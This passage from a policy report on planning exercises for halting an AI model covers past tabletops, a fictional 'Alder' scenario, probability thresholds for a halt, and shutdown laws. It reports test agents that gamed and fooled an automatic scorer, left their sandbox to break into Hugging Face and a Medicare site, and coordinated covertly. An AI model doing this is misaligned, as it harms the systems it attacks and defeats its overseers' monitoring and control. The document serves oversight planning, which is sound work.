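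By October 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with industry leaders among the players, according to Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the organization has now run hundreds of simulations. This is possible because a two-hour discussion without preparation is easy to repeat with new people. RAND's scenarios would be good material for an executive tabletop, but planners would have to build the operational part of a halt exercise themselves.

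### What companies have rehearsed

On 27 April 2026, 14 technology executives spent half a day at the Pentagon for AI TTX 2.0, the US Army's second AI tabletop exercise. Some came from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which could all have a part in a real halt, but the exercise was about using AI for defence. In the scenario, an enemy in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks continuously, faster than human defenders could respond. The Army wanted to know which existing AI tools could help, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

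Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that the players also discussed how to deceive hostile AI agents and which defensive tasks the Army could automate completely. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points for reflection and improvement. His command planned to test new tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days. Neither account mentions anyone considering what to do if one of the Army's own AI systems had to stop. The scenario could fairly easily include this by having a controller report, halfway through the attack, that the model running the Army's defences might be out of control.

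The first AI TTX, in September 2025, attracted about 15 chief executives. Company leaders will evidently come to a short event with a senior host, and the prospect of selling to the Army presumably helps. An agency that invites them to rehearse shutting down their own products has less to offer, but it could give them a say in the procedure, which they might want before a government improvises one.

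AI companies also hold their own exercises. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", while Anthropic declined to comment.

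The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Company planners assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after the midterm elections, so they have a clear reason to practise a shutdown as well. They may already do so, since OpenAI's statement does not rule this out, but Curi describes no such rehearsal. Planners of a host exercise should ask each developer whether it has ever timed a full shutdown of one of its services, even on a test system. They would then know how ambitious their own script can be.

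Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 16 October 2026 that the G7 intends to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Officials had not set a date. In May, the G7's cyber experts had completed a simulation of a large cyberattack across member countries. Many banks depend on the same technology providers, so a single incident can affect several of them. An AI halt could also affect several banks at once if they use the same developer's model, and G7 finance ministers could reasonably include one in their exercises.

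### The part that companies have played

AI developers and cloud companies have taken part in crisis exercises more often than people sometimes say. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined both CISA's 2024 tabletop and the Army's in 2026. Large technology companies have joined national exercises since 2006, when Microsoft, Symantec and McAfee took part in the first Cyber Storm, according to iTnews' *Feds, firms complete cyberterror drill*. Microsoft returned two years later with Cisco and Juniper Networks, among more than 40 companies that CISA counted in that round.

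A company's role in an exercise matters more than its attendance. In 2006, Microsoft had no large AI service to practise halting. Amazon now hosts much of Locked Shields, so its engineers gain experience of running an exercise but not of receiving a government order in one. Even in a recent Cyber Storm, a company's security team could spend three days responding to an intrusion without speaking to the people who run its AI models. Planners could use the participant list CISA published with its report on the 2024 round to find companies they already have contacts with, but they would need to ask those companies for the people who run the AI models.

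Nvidia attended the 2024 tabletop in Reston, so at least one chipmaker has joined an AI exercise. None of the 12 companies that Axios named in the Army's exercise is primarily a chipmaker, though two others asked to remain anonymous. Anthropic is not named for either event, but CISA's list ends with "other leading technology firms", so it may have attended one or both. If Anthropic did not join the Army's exercise, that may be because the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The host of a halt exercise should be an agency that every major developer is willing to work with, because any developer's model could cause the emergency.

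| Exercise | Who played | What the players decided | Did they test carrying out a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI tabletops, from 2024 | US agencies, AI and cloud companies, Nvidia; later also infrastructure companies | No halt decision reported; the lessons were for a playbook | No, discussion only |
| ANSSI at the AI Action Summit, February 2025 | Summit participants | No halt in the storyline | No |
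| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Symposium participants playing US agencies and foreign governments | No halt decision reported | No, simulated decisions only |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency, from spring 2025 | Current and former US officials, analysts | To seek targeted shutdowns of machines and isolate suspect data centres | No, and nobody played a company that received an order |
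| RAND's Viral Uplift, published April 2026 | Officials, analysts and subject experts | To give priority to biological surveillance; restricting models was a matter of debate | No, discussion only |
| The US Army's AI TTX 2.0, April 2026 | Army leaders and 14 technology executives | To pursue AI tools for cyber defence | No; a halt was not the subject |
| RAND Europe's three tabletops, published July 2026 | Senior German, Dutch and French officials | Proposals included restricting access to the model | No, discussion only |
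| OpenAI's preparedness exercises | OpenAI teams | Not public | Not public |

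## The evidence that would trigger a halt

Nobody in the earlier exercises gave the order to stop a model, so nobody had to decide how much evidence would justify it. The designers also had to invent the evidence, but planners now have a real case to copy. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI did not trace them to its own test until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

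### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on their test. About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

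OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, 26 August. Its timeline and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody saw | What they did or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network | On-call staff linked it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
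| 5 July | After heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's detection system flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruder and replaced stolen credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | It blamed an autonomous AI agent system running an unknown model |
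| 17 July | OpenAI read the announcement | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders connected it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared notes and found the connection |

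OpenAI had several chances to stop the test before the agents reached Hugging Face. The staff who investigated on 27 June had already seen the message board, yet on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. An exercise could reproduce this problem by giving the important clue to a junior engineer at Alder whom nobody has a reason to call.

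The companies made the connection almost by accident. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, citing OpenAI's conference talk). Planners could also recreate this by giving Alder and the victim separate lists of account names, with two names in common, and timing how long it takes somebody to compare them.

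Wijk and colleagues found that many of the attacking agents stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some outside process had killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, and short accounts of the incident credit it with stopping the attack. Players should therefore be careful about taking a fall in activity as proof that their own measures worked.

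The trouble continued on 19 July, when agents running a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. A halt order that named only the first model would not have covered them. During the five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, agents also took full control of an underlying server. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but they had to shut down one more version on 29 July.

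### What the players would see

In the invented Alder case, reports could arrive first from a victim, then from a cloud company, an intelligence service, Alder itself and finally a government evaluator. Alder reports late because a developer may hold the best evidence for weeks without understanding it. Each report needs at least one believable explanation other than loss of control.

| Report | What else could explain it | What would help to settle it |
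|---|---|---|
| A victim's intrusion report | Criminals or a foreign state using an AI agent; a security test on the wrong network | Account names and network addresses that the developer can check against its records |
| A cloud company's billing anomaly | Thieves using a stolen account; a misconfigured agent stuck in a loop; a large but legitimate job | A call to the customer |
| An intelligence report | Rumour, disinformation, or a garbled account of an old test | Whether the source saw the events or only heard about them |
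| The developer's logs | An authorised test; a misconfigured agent; an attacker using an employee's account | Records held outside the developer's systems |
| A government evaluator's finding | A badly designed test | A second test of a different kind, and signs of the same behaviour in the live service |

Hugging Face's announcement would make a good template for the first inject. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, thousands of actions by automated agents, and a referral to law enforcement. It did not know whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. The activity turned out to come from a developer's own test, a possibility the company had not suggested. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, later said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously,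 according to Fortune (2026), but a careful human intruder would probably look much the same.

The cloud company's inject might report that a customer's bill has risen twentyfold overnight. The closest equivalent in the real incident was the overloaded service on 4 July. Unusual usage is weak evidence because it often has other causes, and the Cyber Storm IX players found that a cloud provider may see little of what its customers run.

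The intelligence report could be a warning from an allied service that Alder's engineers fear they have lost control of their model. Teams in the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation had trouble verifying such a report. The exercise should let players question whoever wrote the allied service's report, and the controller who answers needs to know exactly how the source got the information.

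Alder's logs would be much more detailed, but the company might also say, truthfully, that they come from a test. OpenAI's agents were also in a test, and they had left it. Three days after OpenAI's public statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, described the incident as "recent testing conducted by OpenAI". That is accurate, but a duty officer who read it quickly might not realise anything had gone wrong. Players who hear "it's only a test" should ask whether the test has stayed within its limits.

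Logs can also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands to fool the automatic scorer. Every case they found was an obvious small trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A script could include two conflicting records of the same hour, one from Alder and one from a cloud company.

If the government evaluator runs a copy of Alder's model and finds that it sometimes tries to evade monitoring, that shows what the model may do under certain conditions, but not what the 1,000 running copies are doing now. The conditions matter a great deal. About 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given those tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. A halt can also make the evaluator's testing harder. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main research model,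 and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. Anyone who orders Alder to lock away its model should consider keeping one isolated copy for testing.

Players will also need a tool for analyzing the evidence. When Hugging Face gave its attack logs to commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A national agency should choose its analysis model before the exercise and make sure it doesn't come from Alder.

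### The Medicare breach

Sometimes only the developer has noticed an incident, and officials have to wait for it to report. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

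News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government took the last nine to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

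The known damage was small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. But Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that when the breach became public on 24 September, the Australian Signals Directorate was still investigating and three other government systems might have been affected.

A legal duty to report might shorten the developer's part of such a delay, but the agency could still leave the report unread. Controllers could send Alder's first warning to the national agency's public email address late on a Friday, and evaluators could time each stage separately.

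### How three reports add up

Suppose officials put the chance that Alder has lost control of its model at 1 in 1,000 before any report arrives. They then hear from the victim, the cloud company and the intelligence service.

A *likelihood ratio* expresses the strength of each report. It is the probability of receiving the report if Alder has lost control, divided by the probability of receiving it if Alder has not. In this invented example the ratios are 20 for the victim, 5 for the cloud company and 10 for the intelligence service. To combine them, officials start with the odds, which are 1 to 999, and multiply:

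(1 ÷ 999) × 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 ÷ 999

These odds are almost exactly even, so the probability is about 50%.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. If the cloud company is only repeating account names from the victim's warning, and the intelligence source has read the same warning, the second and third reports add no evidence. The odds are then 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%.

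Real cases will often fall in between. The cloud company may have started looking because of the victim's warning but found new evidence. If its report now has a ratio of 2 and the intelligence report has a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 60 and the probability is about 5.7%.

The result also depends on the starting probability, for which nobody has good data. If it is 1 in 10,000, three independent reports would raise it only to about 9%, whereas the victim's report alone would raise a starting probability of 1 in 100 to 17%. Officials may disagree about a halt because they began with different estimates of how likely such an event was, so they should write those estimates down before the first inject.

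### How likely is likely enough?

Whether a 2% or a 50% chance justifies a halt depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that Alder has lost control, and *L* the loss if it has and nobody acts. A halt costs *C* whether or not it was necessary, and prevents a share *a* of *L*.

Without a halt, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, officials pay *C* and still expect to lose the part that the halt cannot prevent, *p*(1 − *a*)*L*. The halt is worthwhile if

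*C* + *p*(1 − *a*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *a*)*L* from both sides leaves *C* < *paL*, so officials should halt when

***p* > *C*/(*aL*)**

Suppose a halt would cost $2 billion and avert half of a $100 billion loss. Officials should then order it if the probability of the loss is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If the reports are independent, the probability is 50% and a halt would reduce the expected cost from $50 billion to $27 billion, so officials should order it. If the reports repeat one another, the probability is 2% and a halt would raise the expected cost from about $2 billion to about $3 billion.

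Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 4% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 42. The victim's report supplies 20, so the decision depends on whether the other two reports together supply slightly more than a factor of two. To find out, somebody has to ask the cloud company why it checked that account and the intelligence service what its source actually saw, and two telephone calls might be enough.

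Officials can apply the same rule to each further step. If switching off the machines at the two cloud companies would cost another 3 and avert another tenth of the loss, the threshold for that step is 3 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 30%. At a probability of 5.7%, they should close Alder's own service and leave the cloud machines running, but at 50% they should switch off the cloud machines too.

### Problems with the rule

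The loss, *L*, is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.04%, which is less than the 0.1% that officials assumed before they had any evidence. They would then have to shut Alder down permanently without any reports. Anyone could justify a shutdown this way by assuming a large enough loss.

The rule is more useful when rearranged to show how large the loss would have to be to justify a halt. At a probability of 2%, the loss would have to exceed 200, a hundred times the cost of the halt. At 50%, it would have to exceed only 8. Officials may be unable to estimate *L* but still able to judge whether it could plausibly exceed 200, given the accounts and equipment the agents can reach.

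A second difficulty is that the evidence may belong to the company under suspicion. If an official had telephoned OpenAI on 17 July to ask whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could honestly have said it had no sign that they had. At that point it was worried about being a victim itself. A company's denial is almost no evidence if the company has not searched its logs.

A proper search would provide stronger evidence. Suppose Alder's search would find a real loss of control nine times out of ten. If it finds nothing, a starting probability of 50% falls to about 9%, which is still above the 4% threshold, and one of 2% falls to about 0.2%. If Alder refuses to search, officials should become only a little more suspicious, because an innocent company might also refuse on its lawyers' advice. With a ratio of 2 for the refusal and 20 for the victim's report, the probability is just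 under 4%.

The terms given to outside investigators limit how much they can help. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand transcripts and described the staff as forthcoming. But OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit excluded the quality of its response. METR wants future investigators to have more access, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that supervising authorities and independent evaluators need enforceable access to the evidence on which a stop depends. Both proposals are sensible, but a minister who has an hour to decide cannot wait for a six-day investigation. To decide that quickly, officials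 need evidence from outside the company, such as the victim's records and the cloud companies' bills.

The third problem is that the rule treats a halt as something to do now or never, whereas officials can usually wait and learn more. Suppose a halt now would avert half of the loss and a halt in six hours only 30%, but by then officials would know for certain what had happened. Acting now has an expected cost of 2 + 50*p*. Waiting has an expected cost of 72*p*, since they would pay for the halt and suffer the remaining loss only if Alder had lost control. Acting now is cheaper only if *p* is above about 9%, so the chance to learn more has more than doubled the threshold.

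Waiting makes sense only if officials expect to learn something. If they learn nothing in the six hours, they will have lost part of the benefit of a halt, and the probability needed to justify a late one will have risen to 6.7%. At a probability of 5%, a halt that was justified in the morning would no longer be justified in the afternoon, even though the danger had not decreased. In the Medicare breach, an extreme case, there was little doubt by 10 September about what the agent had done, but a halt could no longer prevent any of it. Before the players agree to wait, a facilitator should ask what they expect to learn, from whom and by when.

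### Fixed triggers or judgement

OpenAI's experience is a good argument for agreeing on triggers in advance. A rule that stopped any test in which agents scanned the internal network, and required a named manager to approve a restart, would have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it is easy to choose the right trigger in hindsight. OpenAI describes agents gaming their tasks as a common problem in training and testing, and nobody outside the company can tell how many harmless tests the rule would also have stopped.

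OpenAI is developing triggers with several levels of severity. They would cover attempts to bypass boundaries or other companies' security controls, and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a return to service. Officials who took part in RAND Europe's three tabletop exercises also wanted agreed thresholds.

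Officials may fail to order a halt even when the evidence meets the trigger. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The danger was visible, and anyone was allowed to press the button. A duty officer who has an ambiguous report and would have to close a multibillion-dollar service is likely to hesitate much longer.

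Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. This suggests that missed stops are common, although harmful incidents alone do not show how often people stop systems without good reason.

Fixed triggers also work less well for behaviour that nobody has seen before. Few people, for example, would have written one for agents running their own message board. A company that knows the threshold may also be tempted to interpret its logs as falling just below it.

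Case-by-case judgement copes better with surprises, but it is harder to defend. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but did not disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Full access returned on 1 July. Without an agreed standard of evidence, neither side could easily show that the other was wrong.

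Fixed triggers are probably best for small steps that are easy to reverse, and judgement for a wide halt. Gruetzemacher argues that his automatic circuit breakers could be installed now with little political difficulty. The halt rule also supports this division. Suppose Alder stops customers from starting new agents for two hours, at a cost of 0.1, and this averts a fifth of the loss. The threshold is 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 0.5%. The victim's report alone justifies that pause, even if the other two reports only repeat it.

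For the Alder case, planners could write these triggers into the exercise:

| What the players learn | What happens |
|---|---|
| A credible victim reports an intrusion by agents that seem to run on Alder's model | Alder preserves its logs and stops new agents from starting for two hours |
| Account names in the victim's records match names in Alder's logs | Alder closes its own service within 30 minutes, unless a named official objects |
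| Copies may be running on machines that neither Alder nor the cloud companies control | Ministers meet within the hour and use their judgement |

The times in this table are guesses, and testing them is one reason to hold the exercise. If enough people take part, planners could give the same injects to two groups, only one of which has the table. Both groups should also play the version of the scenario in which the alarm is false, because the group with the table may decide faster in both versions but wrongly order a halt in that one.

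## Who has the legal power to order a halt

If ministers decide to stop the model in the invented Alder case and the company refuses, somebody needs the legal power to overrule the company. Laws in Korea and Vietnam let officials demand the shutdown of a running AI system. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the EU market. The United States and the United Kingdom have no AI law that grants either power, so their officials would have to persuade Alder or find an older emergency power that fits. Script writers need to know this, because players who watch a minister give an order that no law supports will misunderstand what the government can do.

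### Four questions about any power to stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asks four questions about any power to stop a machine: what can people stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts? The answers are easy for an escalator's stop button. It stops the steps, anyone nearby may press it, seeing somebody trapped is reason enough, and nobody needs special expertise.

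Players in the Alder case could disagree about all four questions. Alder can stop only 700 of the 1,000 copies by itself. An agency might have authority over Alder but not over the two cloud companies. The law might require proof of harm, while officials have only a victim's report. A night engineer at one of the cloud companies may understand what its copies are doing better than anyone at Alder, but have no formal way to start a halt. Planners could write the four answers beside each halt order in the master scenario events list. If they cannot identify who has the legal power to give the order, they should tell the players that the power is fictional.

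Perez assessed forty AI laws, standards and company policies against the same questions. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, which may be an official's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation. California's requirement concerns labelling. If a customer disables a system's ability to mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours.

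None of the forty laws Perez reviewed covers AI agents' servers, chips or power supply, and none specifies who may approve a restart. But Perez left out laws that aren't mainly about AI, so a general emergency law might fill some of these gaps.

### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

The finding that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of AI incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents and recorded what stopped each system or could have stopped it. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, settled most disagreements between the models using rules registered in advance, and personally decided some of the difficult cases.

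In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez concluded that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

Much of this apparent case for new legal powers comes from deepfakes and similar material. Under Perez's coding rules, the spread of AI-generated content through online platforms automatically counted as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. In the incidents that most resemble a runaway agent, the missing part was usually technology rather than law. This was true in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm, and in 30 of 35 cases in which the system acted largely by itself. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents.

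The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or important, and found that five needed changing. The database probably misses many successful stops, since an incident that somebody prevents quietly may never reach the news.

The study suggests that a new law would not be enough in a case like Alder's, because a minister could gain the power to give an order that nobody can carry out. An exercise can test this by giving the players full legal authority in one session and counting how many copies they stop.

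### The European Union

Under Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this article against Alder, but the article sets no timetable for emergencies. It concerns the model's availability on the EU market, so it would probably not apply to copies that run in Virginia for American customers.

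Article 26(5) places a duty on *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. A European power company might therefore have to switch off Alder's agent before any government had made a decision, while a software firm using the same agent to write code would have no such duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, so planners should check whether this one will apply on the day of the exercise.

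Perez's main criticism of Article 26(5) is that the deployer judges for itself whether there is a risk, using instructions the provider wrote. The criticism is fair, though a deployer sometimes has good evidence of its own, such as a bill that has risen twentyfold overnight.

High-risk systems must also have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority has the legal power to press it. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and may give it up to 15 working days to do so. If the company fails to act, they can restrict or withdraw the system themselves. Each party mainly has to notify the next, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. Evaluators in a European exercise should still ask for that confirmation.

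### What American officials can do now

Executive Order 14,409, issued in June 2026, gives no official the power to halt a model. It provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before releasing them more widely, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It assigns AI security tasks to the Homeland Security, War and Treasury secretaries, among others, but names no leader. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six AI companies signed in September, is also voluntary and does not mention halting a system.

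Officials may still have more influence than these documents suggest. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, though no law required it to. The export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month restricted foreign access and was not an exercise of a general power to stop AI. A script could reasonably begin with a senior official phoning Alder's chief executive to ask for a voluntary shutdown. In the most common kind of stop in Perez's data (76 of 241), a company or other private organisation itself decided to stop the system.

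State laws can help officials find out about an incident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

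Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, argue that California's 24-hour rule lets the state respond quickly to an emergency. Perez is more doubtful, because neither law specifies what the recipient should do with the report or ensures that the recipient has the expertise and authority to intervene. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's warning went unread for almost 36 hours, which supports Perez's doubt. Controllers could send Alder's report to the Californian office and see whether anyone there knows which federal agency to call.

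Some older emergency laws might apply to a data centre, though none fits well. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act is the most useful for GridEx. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary may order the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take measures that protect or restore the reliability of the grid. The secretary can issue these orders without a prior hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. If Alder's agents were attacking grid control systems, the secretary might be able to order utilities to disconnect a data centre. If the agents were only copying model weights, the power would probably not apply. The law also refers to a "malicious act", and lawyers could argue about whether an AI agent can commit one.

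Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president may close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. It is unclear whether a data centre counts as such a facility. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block certain transactions involving foreign interests, but only in response to a threat that comes substantially from abroad. The president might be able to use it to stop Alder from serving a foreign customer, but it is a poor basis for shutting down an American company's service at home.

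### Bills before Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, is the bill closest to what a halt exercise needs. Ted Lieu introduced it in the House on 23 July with one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, and it went to a subcommittee. It would require large developers to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argue that developers with good controls will be able to sell into higher-stakes markets. That may persuade some companies to build the controls without a legal requirement, but the bill's emergency power matters more for an exercise.

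The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of CISA, could order a developer to take proportionate action after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
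- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The fourth is so broad that a fairly ordinary malfunction might qualify. But the secretary has to determine that the incident has already happened, and a credible risk of one is not enough for an order.

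The definition also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer for the government would say the exception ended once the agents left the test environment, while a lawyer for the company might say the test was still running. Planners could give Alder the same argument and see how long the officials take to answer it.

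After an order, the developer would have to preserve the model weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance. The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer would have 60 days from the order to petition a federal appeals court. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. Perez points out that the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart.

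The bill would cover Alder's own service, assuming the model cost over $100 million in computing power to develop and brings in at least $500 million a year. A cloud company that sells access to the model could also be covered if it earned that much from those sales. A company that only rents out servers probably would not be covered, even if customers ran the 200 copies on them. Nobody could use the bill to stop the last 100 copies without first finding out who was running them.

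Several other proposals deal mainly with whether a company may release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

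Alder's model is already on sale, so a power to block releases might not help. Planners should check that a power from one of these bills covers models already in service before giving it to players.

A draft bill from Senate negotiators in September would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). John Kennedy was about to introduce a separate kill-switch bill, but senators did not expect it to advance, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

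Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so planners for GridEx IX should base the script on existing law. They could add a session in which players have the powers in the AI Kill Switch Act, to show legislators how the bill might work before they vote on a new version.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or service provider to activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might ask a company to activate one that does not exist. The law also does not specify which agency is in charge, so a Korean script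 could have two agencies send Alder different requests within the same hour.

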